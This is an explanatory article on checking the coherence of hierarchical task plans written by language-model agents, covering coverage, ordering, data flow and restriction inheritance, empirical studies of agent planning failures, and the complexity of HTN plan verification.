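# Checking decomposition coherence in AI agents' hierarchical task plans

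## What a hierarchical plan is and when its levels agree

A hierarchical task plan splits a large task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, down to steps that a person, a program or a tool can carry out directly. Planning programs have worked this way since the mid-1970s. AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, now write such plans for themselves when a user gives them a long task. The levels of a plan can disagree. The subtasks may leave out part of the task above them, a step may need a file that no other step makes, or a rule the user set at the top level may not be passed down to the step that should follow it. Decomposition coherence means agreement between the levels in coverage, order, data and restrictions.

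### The parts of a plan

A hierarchical plan is a tree, called the plan tree, with the whole task at the root. When the planner splits a task, that task is a parent task and its parts are subtasks. Each leaf is a step, which is one action or tool call that the planner does not split further. A decomposition replaces one parent task with a set of subtasks and specifies their order and the data that passes between them.

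*Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the video game Minecraft. The task "build a bridge" splits into building a floor and two railings. One way to build a railing is to place a block at each end and join them with a row, and building the row is a task that splits further. Every branch ends in steps that each place one block at given coordinates.

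Each step has a precondition, which must hold before the step can start, and an effect, which the step makes true. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, set out the usual formal version. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at some moment. A step is applicable in $s$ if $s$ contains every fact that the precondition requires and none that it forbids. Carrying the step out gives the new state

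$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{eff}^-) \cup \mathrm{eff}^+$$

where $\mathrm{eff}^-$ is the set of facts that the step makes false and $\mathrm{eff}^+$ the set that it makes true. A sequence of steps is executable if each one is applicable in the state that the previous one left. In the hierarchical task network (HTN), the formal model that their survey covers, the permitted ways of splitting each task are part of the problem from the start.

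Levels can depend on each other in ways that no single level shows. Strictly, placing a block should have the precondition that the block will not float. Köhn and colleagues omit this precondition because their decompositions already put the blocks in a workable order. If someone rewrote the decompositions, no precondition at the lowest level would rule out a floating block.

Language-model agents usually decide for themselves how to split a task. Much of what passes between their steps is artefacts, meaning anything that one step produces and a later one uses, such as a file, table or variable. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, stores each subtask as a record with an identifier, a plain-language description, a list of prerequisite subtasks, the expected output, and fields for difficulty, type of work and priority. The prerequisites form a directed acyclic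 graph, so no subtask waits for its own result.

The agent must also decide where to stop splitting. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (2026) includes a prompt for household tasks in a text game. Under this prompt, the top-level agent tags each subgoal either as atomic (a single permitted action, such as picking something up) or as one for a lower-level agent to split again. There is a maximum depth, but the agent does not have to reach it.

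### Why agents split tasks

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and large tasks exceed that limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, each with its own context window. One test question was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them, but a single agent searching sequentially did not. On the company's internal test, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than the single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

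More recent evidence is less favorable to delegation, at least for programming. Zhang's *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) compared a single agent with one that delegates to parallel subagents, on tasks that required a whole program. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told the single agent to probe the reference program first recovered most of it. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports advice from Diane Sarkis of Anthropic to merge many subagents back into one, partly because each handoff is a summary and summaries lose details. This removes the handoffs, but a single agent can still leave a subtask off its own list.

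*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task as finely as possible, with one step per call to the model, and acknowledges that this gives a task of $s$ steps $s$ points of failure instead of one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a hundred steps all succeed only about 37% of the time. The paper responds that small, separate steps make errors easier to correct along the way.

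The most important point for coherence is that an agent at the bottom of the hierarchy may see little of the whole plan. Cursor, a code editor company, ran a system in which planners create tasks and can start sub-planners for particular areas, while workers carry out the tasks without coordinating with each other or considering the larger goal. Fortune (2026) put the number of agents in the hundreds. Such a worker cannot fill in what the planner left out of its assignment. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) offers some support for this concern, since agents with the whole hierarchy in their prompt were significantly more accurate than agents with only its lowest level.

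### An example: two shops

Suppose an agent must find which of two shops, North or South, had the larger rise in yearly sales, using only audited figures. From one year to the next, North's sales rose from 200,000 to 230,000 euros and South's from 300,000 to 330,000 dollars. The user supplies an exchange rate of 1.10 dollars per euro for both years. North's rise of 30,000 euros is therefore 33,000 dollars, which is larger than South's 30,000 dollars. If the agent's plan ignores currency, the agent will see a rise of 30,000 for both shops and report a tie.

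A sound plan has three subtasks and five steps:

| Subtask | Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | 1. Get North's audited sales for both years | North's audited accounts | `north_sales`, in euros |
| | 2. Get South's audited sales for both years | South's audited accounts | `south_sales`, in dollars |
| Work out each rise | 3. Subtract North's first year from its second and convert to dollars | `north_sales`, exchange rate | `north_rise`, in dollars |
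| | 4. Subtract South's first year from its second | `south_sales` | `south_rise`, in dollars |
| Write the answer | 5. Name the shop with the larger rise | `north_rise`, `south_rise` | the answer |

### Five conditions for coherence

A plan tree is coherent when it meets five conditions.

1. Coverage: completing all the subtasks completes the parent task.
2. No needless subtasks: each subtask contributes something that the parent task needs.
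3. Executable order: the precondition of every step holds when its turn comes.
4. Sourced inputs: whatever a step reads comes from another step or from outside the plan, and is of the right kind.
5. Inherited restrictions: a restriction on a parent task reaches every subtask that it concerns.

Coverage and the ban on needless subtasks have an older formal version in requirements engineering, the work of settling what a system must do before anyone builds it. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde says that a set of subgoals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ correctly refines a parent goal $G$ if it passes three tests. The subgoals, together with the known facts about the domain, must guarantee $G$ (completeness). They must not contradict each other or those facts (consistency). And if any single subgoal is removed, the rest must no longer guarantee $G$ (minimality).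 The consistency test is needed because a contradiction logically implies everything, so contradictory subgoals would "guarantee" any parent goal.

His train example shows how easy it is to miss a gap in coverage. The parent goal is that a train gets from its block of track to the next one. It is split into two subgoals, that the signal will at some point turn to "go" and that a train facing a "go" signal moves on. These don't guarantee the parent goal, because a train could roll backwards before the signal changes and never reach the next block, even though both subgoals are satisfied. The plan also needs a subgoal that the train waits on its block until the signal turns to "go".

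Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply similar ideas to language-model agents but define completeness more loosely. Their subtasks must together include all the necessary information from the user's query. This is easier to check than a guarantee but weaker, because a list of subtasks could mention both shops, both years and the audited accounts without including a comparison of the two rises. *Language models are robotic planners* (2024) stays closer to van Lamsweerde. It recasts a robot's task as a parent goal with its steps as subgoals, and its diagrams mark each refinement as complete or possibly incomplete.

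Minimality, the ban on needless subtasks, requires some judgement. Applied strictly, it would rule out re-adding a column of figures to catch mistakes, or including a fallback that the agent needs only if its first choice fails. Li and colleagues want no redundant subtasks, but they do want spare agents in case one is unavailable. A sensible check flags work that serves no purpose in the plan but allows deliberate safeguards.

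Order and inputs are easier to confuse. If step 4 runs before step 2, a step does write the table `south_sales`, but too late. If no step writes the table, reordering cannot help. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a planner that makes both problems easier to see by requiring structured inputs and outputs and giving each one a unique name that stays the same throughout the plan. Because a name can match when the content does not, the condition also requires the right kind of input, such as a table with the right columns or an amount in the right currency.

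Restrictions are probably the easiest to lose, because a plan can look complete without them. *EffGen*'s record has no separate field for them, so "audited figures only" has to go in a free-text description. A planner can copy some restrictions unchanged, such as "audited", which belongs in steps 1 and 2 of the example, but it has to divide others among the subtasks. If a trip has a budget of 1,000 euros, a planner that copies "spend at most 1,000 euros" into both the flight and the hotel subtasks has allowed 2,000.

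The conditions also differ in how much of the tree a checker has to examine. Checking coverage requires only one parent task and its subtasks. Checking inputs requires looking across branches, because step 5 reads what steps 3 and 4 wrote under a different parent. Checking a restriction may require tracing it from the root to a leaf, because any decomposition along the way could drop it.

### Six faults

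Each row below changes one thing in the sound plan and leaves the rest alone.

| Fault | Change to the plan | Condition broken | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing year | Step 1 gets only North's second year | Coverage | Step 3 has nothing to subtract |
| Table never written | Step 2 shows South's figures on screen and saves no table | Sourced inputs | Step 4 looks for `south_sales` and finds nothing |
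| Mixed currencies | Step 3 omits the conversion, so `north_rise` is in euros | Sourced inputs (wrong kind) | The answer is a tie |
| Wrong order | Step 5 comes before step 4 | Executable order | There is no `south_rise` to compare yet |
| Lost restriction | Step 2 omits the word "audited" | Inherited restrictions | The agent may use a draft figure |
| Needless step | An extra step counts each shop's staff | No needless subtasks | The answer is right, at extra cost |

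The lost restriction can do the most damage for its size. Suppose a draft report gives South's second-year sales as 335,000 dollars. If the agent uses that figure, South's rise becomes 35,000 dollars, South overtakes North, and the run finishes without an error message. The missing table and the wrong order are less harmful, because a program that can't find a table normally stops. But a language model may fill the gap with a plausible number and continue, so these faults can also produce an answer with no sign of error.

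Some of the labels are debatable. The missing year starts as a coverage gap, but it first appears at step 3, as an input with a missing row. A checker that matched only names and units would pass that input, because `north_sales` exists and is in euros. The missing conversion could also have counted as a coverage gap if the parent task had asked for each rise in dollars. It didn't, so the first clear disagreement is between what step 3 writes and what step 5 needs.

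### Right goal, coherent plan, competent execution

A coherent plan can still be of little use if its top-level goal is wrong. The shops' owner may want to know which shop to expand, and profit might matter more than sales for that decision. Every level of a plan based on sales would still agree with the level above it. Van Lamsweerde states that completeness is relative to the goals identified and the facts known. To find the goals above a stated one, he has engineers ask why anybody wants it. Here they would need to ask the owner, because the plan tree does not contain the answer.

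A coherent plan can also fail in execution. If the agent at step 1 misreads 230,000 as 203,000, North's rise shrinks to 3,300 dollars and South wins. An incoherent plan can still produce the right answer if the agent at step 5 notices that one amount is in euros and converts it. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the plan was coherent, and a wrong answer may be due to an execution error rather than an incoherent plan.

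Whether an agent can do its subtask, which Li and colleagues call solvability, is a borderline case of agreement between levels. Their example is a question about how much tin, added to 100 kg of copper, lowers the melting point to 800 °C. A planner might give a search agent the subtask "Determine the melting point of tin and copper". Nothing is missing from the subtask, yet the search may return a poor answer because it involves two metals at once, and two separate searches would do better. The levels agree here, but the subtask is a bad fit for the agent that receives it.

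The border also moves once a plan is running. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues have a conventional planning program lay out a trip and language-model agents make the bookings. The top-level plan covers places and means of transport, and an agent may come across details it leaves out, such as the hotel's check-in time. The paper distinguishes execution-level failures, where a retry is enough, from cases where the agent carries out its action successfully but the result violates the plan, for instance by breaking the schedule. In the second case, each booking may be competent on its own, and the plan may have looked coherent when the program wrote it.

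### Before, during and after execution

A static check examines the plan before any step runs. Li and colleagues train a small model to predict how well an agent will handle a subtask, based on the subtask's wording and a description of the agent, so that a poor match can be sent back to the planner before the subtask runs. A run-time check examines results as they arrive. In the travel system of Daneshi and colleagues, a monitoring module examines the state of the trip after each booking and starts replanning if something conflicts. A check after execution examines the answer and the log of the run. Anthropic used an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of others, to score research reports for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and used full traces of runs to find out why agents had failed.

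The six faults become detectable at different times. A static check can find the unwritten table, the wrong order and the staff count if the plan lists what each step reads and writes. It can find the mixed currencies only if the plan also includes units; otherwise they can first be caught at run time, when step 3 outputs an amount in euros. The missing year can be found before execution if the plan lists which years step 1 will fetch, or at run time if someone counts the rows. Anyone who compares step 2 with the original request can spot the missing word "audited" before execution. Afterwards, a reader who has only the answer "South" cannot tell that it rests on a draft figure, and must check the log to see which document step 2 opened.

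## How language-model agents get decompositions wrong

The six faults in the two-shops plan are made up, but studies of working agents have found faults similar to most of them. Many of the best examples come from web agents, which are language models that use websites by clicking and typing. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares such agents' plans with human plans for 104 tasks on live sites.

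### Web agents' plans beside human ones

The tasks come from a benchmark in which experts had marked the points an agent must pass to reach each goal. gpt-5-nano turned these marks into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The same model then planned the tasks from scratch, once in plain language and once in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that gives every action explicit preconditions and effects. An LLM judge, also gpt-5-nano, compared each of these plans with the corrected plan for the same task. It labelled every step in the corrected plan as matched exactly, partly covered, split into several steps or missing, and listed the steps in the model's plan that matched nothing.

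| | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Model steps that match no human step | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of subgoals (human plans: 3.04) | 5.51 | 4.39 |

Models' plans rarely omit a human step entirely, and slightly more often omit part of one. One task asked for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's plain-language plan filtered for years before 2015, "i.e., 2014 and earlier", which drops the lower limit and also excludes 2015 itself. This is a lost restriction, like the missing word "audited" in the two-shops plan. Lower in the tree, agents sometimes left out a whole step, entering a ZIP code and treating the subgoal as finished without checking the search results.

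Too much detail is far more common than too little. One user wanted the deals for Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. The human plan has two steps. The model's plain-language plan has five, and the last one reports each deal's discount, eligibility and method of redemption, which the user hadn't asked for. But splitting a step more finely isn't always a fault. Aghzal and colleagues found that 68% of the splits in plain-language plans, and 73% of those in PDDL plans, replaced a subgoal the agent could not carry out with ones it could.

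Detail does more harm when it depends on things the planner has not seen. A plan for finding a man's winter coat on clearance included a step to select a clearance filter, although the planner was working from the home page and had no evidence that the shop offered one. In a subtler case, a PDDL plan for adding the highest-rated activity to a wish list selects the top search result, which is the right one only if the results are already sorted by rating.

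Wrong dependencies are harder to document because steps can be ordered differently from the human plan and still be correct. The PDDL plan for the Six Flags task opens the deals section before selecting the park, while the human plan starts at the park's own page. The model's order is wrong if the deals section shows offers for whichever park is currently selected, but harmless if the section has its own park menu. The run did not show which is the case, because the agent repeatedly failed to select the park.

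These percentages measure distance from one human plan, so a sound plan that takes another route also scores badly. The researchers agreed with 82% of the 50 judge verdicts they checked on finished subgoals and 86% of the 50 on finished tasks, but those checks do not cover the step matching. The benefit of formal notation also varies by model. PDDL reduced unmatched steps for all three models in the study, but omissions barely changed with claude-haiku-4.5 (7.5% in plain language, 7.3% in PDDL) and rose slightly with gemini-flash-2.5 (11.6% to 12.4%). All three are low-cost models from 2025, and larger ones may well do better.

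### A formal baseline from January 2025

No rule book says which ways of splitting a web task are valid, which is why that study needed human plans for comparison. HTN problems come with such rules. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*, took 614 problems in 15 domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. They gave them to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, one of the stronger models of its day. The model had to write a plan together with the decompositions behind it, with no feedback and no second attempt. The competition's official verifier, a program that tests plans against the rules of each problem, scored the output on four measures:

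| Measure | What it requires | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible plan | The plan is syntactically correct | 190 (31%) |
| Correct plan | The plan is executable and reaches a goal state | 25 (4%) |
| Feasible decomposition | The decomposition is syntactically correct | 16 (3%) |
| Correct decomposition | The decomposition agrees with the plan | 0 |

(The paper's abstract gives 3% for correct plans, but 25 out of 614 is 4%.)

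The model's score of zero is less informative than it looks, because only 16 decompositions were well-formed enough to judge, and a model with a modest ability to decompose tasks could easily get all 16 wrong. Most of the failures were formatting errors that kept a decomposition from being judged.

The model rarely produced a correct plan together with a well-formed decomposition. Of the 25 correct plans, 22 came from three domains (18 of them from the card game Freecell) in which the model did not produce a single well-formed decomposition. A working list of steps is therefore no evidence that the hierarchy above it is sound. Puerta-Merino and colleagues suggest that a language model has a fixed amount of computation and cannot meet several demands at once. But the counts would look much the same if the notation for decompositions were simply harder to write.

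These numbers are out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026, so how today's models would score on the four measures is unknown. Later work on language models and HTN planning has addressed other questions. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote search heuristics, which estimate which options look most promising, and a planning program used them to do the decomposing. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) deals with models that write the HTN rules themselves.

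### Whether planning or execution is the bottleneck

Aghzal and colleagues blame execution more than planning. To separate the two, they gave the agents the human plans, so that bad high-level plans could not explain the failures. With gpt-5-nano, the agent completed all the subgoals in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The other two models succeeded at 29.2% and 17.3%. Agents clicked on things that did nothing (34.2% of gpt-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged) and tried to open addresses that did not exist. One agent was supposed to filter by "Safety department" but clicked a button marked "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

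Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, call planning "a primary bottleneck". They argue that agents plan over one long history that mixes all the subtasks together, so a mistake in one subtask disturbs decisions in others. In their system, a supervisor splits the task into a graph of subtasks, and a planner and an executor receive only the current subtask and the results it depends on. After each batch of subtasks, the system revises the rest of the graph.

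On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with budgets and other constraints, the system met 32.5% of the hard constraints with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, against 15% for ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. But only 0.83% of its trips met every constraint, against none for ReAct, and with GPT-4o none of its trips did. On ScienceWorld, a text-based environment where agents must react to each result, the system scored slightly below ReAct with DeepSeek-V3.2 and slightly above it with GPT-4o. The results show that better-organised planning can help, but not that planning is the main obstacle, because no agent was tested with a plan known to be good.

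Aghzal and colleagues replaced the plan and measured what still went wrong, while Li, Xu and colleagues reorganised the planning and measured what improved. An agent that is bad at both planning and execution would produce both results. The tasks also contribute to the difference. A web task needs about three subgoals, so there is little to get wrong in the high-level plan, but it requires a lot of accurate clicking on an unfamiliar page. In TravelPlanner, the agent gathers information through tools, and the difficulty lies in meeting constraints that apply across the whole trip.

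Part of the disagreement is about where planning stops. In the web study, turning a subgoal into clicks counts as execution, but it is also the lowest decomposition in the plan tree, so the unchecked ZIP code could be a planning error or an execution error. Some evidence also suggests that the human plans were not the best ones for these agents. After one round of replanning, with knowledge of what had happened on the site, gpt-5-nano's plain-language plans matched the human ones less often (56.1% of steps exactly, down from 60.6%) but worked better. Some of that gain may come from having a second try. Still, execution can't explain all the failures that remained with human plans. Blaming execution seems sound for short web tasks and small models, but I would not extend that conclusion to long tasks with many linked constraints.

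### Handoffs between agents

When several agents share a plan, the decomposition can also fail at a handoff, where one agent passes a brief or a result to another. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of such systems into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. In one of their examples, a phone agent never tells its supervisor what format a username must have, though the supervisor needs to know it.

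Five of the failure modes concern decomposition and handoffs. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8% of the failures, drifting from the task for 7.4%, proceeding without asking for clarification for 6.8%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and withholding information for 0.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same percentages, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

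Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% of the failures, but this overstates the problems with handoffs because the category also includes agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. The four modes that clearly involve a handoff or an assigned task (drift, missing clarification, ignored input and withheld information) account for about 17% of the failures.

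Counting the runs with at least one misalignment failure gives a much larger number. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) reports such a failure in 53.3% of the same 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks. The two figures are compatible because a single run can contain several failures.

Later studies suggest that the mix of failures depends heavily on how a system is built. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the 14 modes to more than 1,600 failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model. Ignored input was prominent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, when something other than the agent chose the time to consult. It was rarer on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

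All these shares are uncertain. *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision of the taxonomy has different percentages from earlier ones. The labels also depend on judgement. In *MAESTRO* (2026), LLM judges given the same final response and the same correct answer disagreed about why a run had failed.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has 20 handoffs and each is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that none is wrong is

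$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so about a third of such plans contain at least one bad handoff.

The 98% is only an assumption, but He tried to estimate the real rate from 1,012 of the runs, those in which he could count the handoffs. His model gives the chance that a run with $h$ handoffs shows misalignment as

$$1 - (1-\alpha)(1-q)^h$$

where $q$ is the chance that one handoff goes wrong and $\alpha$ is a baseline for the framework, which covers failures that do not depend on the number of handoffs. The estimate is that 93.9% of handoffs go right. If only drift and ignored input count as failures, it is 97.7%. Over 20 handoffs, these rates leave 28% and 63% of plans without a bad one.

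This is a single-author preprint, and the estimate rests mainly on one framework, Magentic, where misalignment clearly rose with the number of handoffs. The pattern is much weaker across frameworks. MetaGPT typically has 4 handoffs and ChatDev 14, yet 63.2% and 62.1% of their runs, respectively, show misalignment. Misalignment may also cause extra handoffs, because a run that has gone wrong tends to loop and log more of them. The true rate of good handoffs is therefore probably higher than 93.9%.

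Whether the 67% figure depends on independence comes down to what the 98% measures. If it is the chance that a handoff is right given that all the earlier ones were, then 67% is correct whatever happens after the first mistake. But if it is the share of all handoffs in a set of logs that were right, the mistakes may be concentrated in a few plans. In the extreme case, a mistake at the top spoils all 20 handoffs in 2% of plans, and 98% of plans, rather than 67%, have no bad handoffs.

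Real plan trees lie between these cases, because an error high in the tree reaches everything below it. If the planner in the two-shops example drops the word "audited" from the subtask "Collect the figures", both step 1 and step 2 may use draft figures, whereas dropping it from step 2 alone puts only South's figures at risk. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and checking an early decomposition protects more of the plan than checking a leaf.

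Later agents do not reliably catch earlier agents' mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. However, as He notes, a subagent that has misunderstood its brief usually still returns something usable.

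Information can also get lost when subagents report back up the hierarchy. One researcher found that after 550 searches that each returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned that result only 57% of the time. He uses this figure to estimate how much information survives each summary in a hierarchy. The estimate is rough because the agent may not have needed the result, and a search result differs from a subagent's report.

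### A million steps with a supplied decomposition

The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* completed over a million steps without a mistake, although an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of doing so. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

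The system asked the model gpt-4.1-mini for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and the right answer competes with only one wrong one, the chance that all $s$ steps come out right with a lead of $k$ votes is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For $p = 0.999$ and the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of a perfect run is about 35% with a lead of two votes and about 99.9% with a lead of three.

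This formula also assumes that errors are independent, but some in the experiment were not. When the researchers handled malformed answers leniently, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected from independent errors. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

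The researchers, not the agents, chose the decomposition. They fixed in advance that one step meant one move, and they put the overall strategy into every prompt. Each agent received the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The researchers did this to test execution separately from the ability to find a strategy. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one, but the million-step run did not depend on that.

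The result is therefore evidence about carrying out a sound plan, but little evidence about whether agents can write one. Voting would not help with a bad decomposition, because if every prompt contained the same wrong strategy, agents that followed it faithfully would agree on the wrong moves. The handoffs were also unusually easy, because the disk positions can be stated briefly and exactly, and they are all the next agent needs to know. None of this is true of a brief for a research subagent.

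The paper includes a first trial in which agents create the decomposition themselves. One agent splits a task into two simpler ones and states how to combine their results, other agents vote on competing splits, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve directly. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task with easily computed answers and well-known ways of splitting it. They leave the automatic discovery of good decompositions as an open question.

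## Checking a plan against fixed decomposition rules

If someone has written down every permitted method of splitting each task, a program can check a plan strictly without running any steps or comparing it with a human plan. Planning researchers call this plan verification. The program decides whether the plan is executable and whether the methods can produce it from the given task. The answer is a definite yes or no, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the methods.

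### The formal problem

Besides steps, an HTN problem contains compound tasks, which the planner must split. A task network is a set of tasks with a partial order: some tasks must come before others, while the order of the rest stays open. Formally, it is a triple $(T, \prec, \alpha)$, where $T$ is a set of identifiers, $\prec$ is the order, and $\alpha$ maps each identifier to a task name. The identifiers are necessary because the same task can occur more than once. A method $(c, tn)$ allows the planner to replace the compound task $c$ with the network $tn$. The problem also includes an initial state $s_I$ and an initial task network $tn_I$, which often contains a single task.

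Applying a method replaces one compound task in the network with a copy of the method's network. The new subtasks inherit the compound task's ordering constraints, so tasks that had to come before the compound task must now come before all its subtasks, and likewise for tasks that had to come after it.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, define when a sequence of steps solves such a problem. It must pass two tests:

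1. Derivation: some series of method applications turns $tn_I$ into a network that contains only steps, and the sequence lists exactly those steps in an order that the network allows.
2. Execution: the sequence is executable from $s_I$.

The two-shops plan becomes an HTN problem with four methods:

| Compound task | What may replace it |
|---|---|
| Compare the shops | Collect the figures, then work out each rise, then write the answer |
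| Collect the figures | Step 1 (get North's sales), then step 2 (get South's sales) |
| Work out each rise | Step 3 (North's rise), then step 4 (South's rise) |
| Write the answer | Step 5 (name the shop with the larger rise) |

A plan can pass either test and fail the other. If step 2 runs before step 1, every step is still applicable, but the methods cannot produce that order. If North has not yet published its audited accounts, the methods still produce the usual five steps, but step 1 is not applicable.

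### When the planner supplies the tree

Verification is much easier if the planner outputs its plan tree along with the steps. For each parent task, the verifier looks for a method with the same subtasks and checks that the steps follow the method's order. It then goes through the steps one by one, updating the state. For the two shops, the verifier compares four decompositions with the methods and simulates five steps.

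Planners do not normally output the tree, since only the steps have to be carried out. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019), which proposed an HTN track at the International Planning Competition, therefore asked for the tree as a second output so that the organisers could verify plans in reasonable time. It also insisted that all entrants use the same set of methods. If each team wrote its own, the contest would measure the skill of the people writing the methods, and each planner would be solving a slightly different problem.

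The 2020 competition required planners to report their decomposition trees. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*, by Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, describes two problems this causes. Many planners rewrite a problem before solving it, so they have to undo the rewriting to report a tree in the original terms. A program that shortens a finished plan may have no tree for the shortened plan. In 2025, the competition's verifier found no correct decompositions in a language model's output.

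Checking a plan can be hard even when the decomposition tree is supplied. If a partially ordered plan contains many steps with the same name, and the tree gives only the names, the verifier has to work out which leaf corresponds to which step. Behnke and colleagues proved that this matching can be as hard as finding a copy of one graph inside another. The planner can remove this difficulty by labeling each subtask with its place in the method and each leaf with its position in the plan.

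### Why finding the tree is hard

A verifier that isn't given a tree has to find one, a problem that the 2015 paper proved is NP-complete. A correct tree can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

Part of the proof limits how large a tree the verifier has to consider. A method might replace one task with one other task, and a chain of such replacements could go on forever without adding a step. But if the chain is longer than the number of compound tasks, some task must appear in it twice, and the verifier can cut out the loop. For a plan of $n$ steps and a problem with $|C|$ compound tasks, fewer than $n(|C|+1)$ rounds of decomposition are therefore enough. In the two-shop example, that means fewer than 25 rounds, and the actual tree needs four.

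The other part shows that finding the tree is at least as hard as vertex cover, the well-known problem of deciding whether some $k$ points of a graph touch all its lines. For example, if a graph has points A, B and C and lines AB and BC, the answer for $k = 1$ is yes, because B touches both lines.

Behnke and colleagues turn this into a verification problem by creating one kind of step for each point and a plan that contains each kind once per line, here two As, two Bs and two Cs. Each line becomes a compound task that a method can replace with a step for either of its ends. Each point left out of the cover becomes a task that must turn into two copies of a single step. With $k = 1$, two points are left out. If their tasks use up the As and Cs, two Bs remain, one for each line, and the methods have produced the plan.

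Now add a line AC. There are three lines, so the plan has three steps of each kind. The two left-out points use up all the steps for two of the letters, and some line always joins those two points. Its task has no step left to become, so the methods cannot produce the plan, just as no single point touches all three lines. (For larger $k$, the construction adds filler tasks that can become any step.)

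The steps in this proof have no preconditions or effects, the methods impose no order, and the tree is only two levels deep. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing among methods, and simplifying the steps doesn't remove it.

Ordering alone can also make verification hard, even when there is nothing to decompose. Suppose several workers each have a fixed list of reads and writes, and a log records every read and write without naming the worker. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether the log could be an interleaving of those lists is NP-complete, even with only two kinds of step and no preconditions or effects. If the number of lists is fixed, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Verification is therefore much less of a concern for a plan with a few parallel workers than for one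 with hundreds.

If every method puts its subtasks in a single fixed order, verification takes polynomial time whatever the number of methods. This result assumes that the rules are already grounded, meaning that there is a separate rule for each shop, year and file. Real rule sets use variables, such as "get the sales of shop $x$", and grounding can make the rule set far longer. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) showed in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that verification directly on rules with variables is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask and EXPTIME-complete if some methods are empty. Both classes are thought to be harder than NP, and a fixed order no longer makes verification easier. Almost all existing verifiers ground the rules first.

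### Verification as parsing

When the order is fixed, methods work like grammar rules. A rule of English grammar might let a sentence become a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, just as the method for "Collect the figures" lets that task become step 1 followed by step 2. Compound tasks correspond to phrases and steps to words, so checking a plan amounts to parsing a sentence.

CYK, a standard parsing algorithm named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami, fills in a table with one cell for every unbroken stretch of the plan. Each cell lists the tasks that could produce exactly that stretch. The algorithm starts with single steps and works up to longer stretches. It tries every way of splitting each longer stretch in two and checks whether some rule joins a task from the left part with a task from the right part.

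The check joins only two parts at a time, so the three-part method for "Compare the shops" needs a helper task. This task, "Finish", stands for "Work out each rise" followed by "Write the answer". "Compare the shops" becomes "Collect the figures" followed by "Finish".
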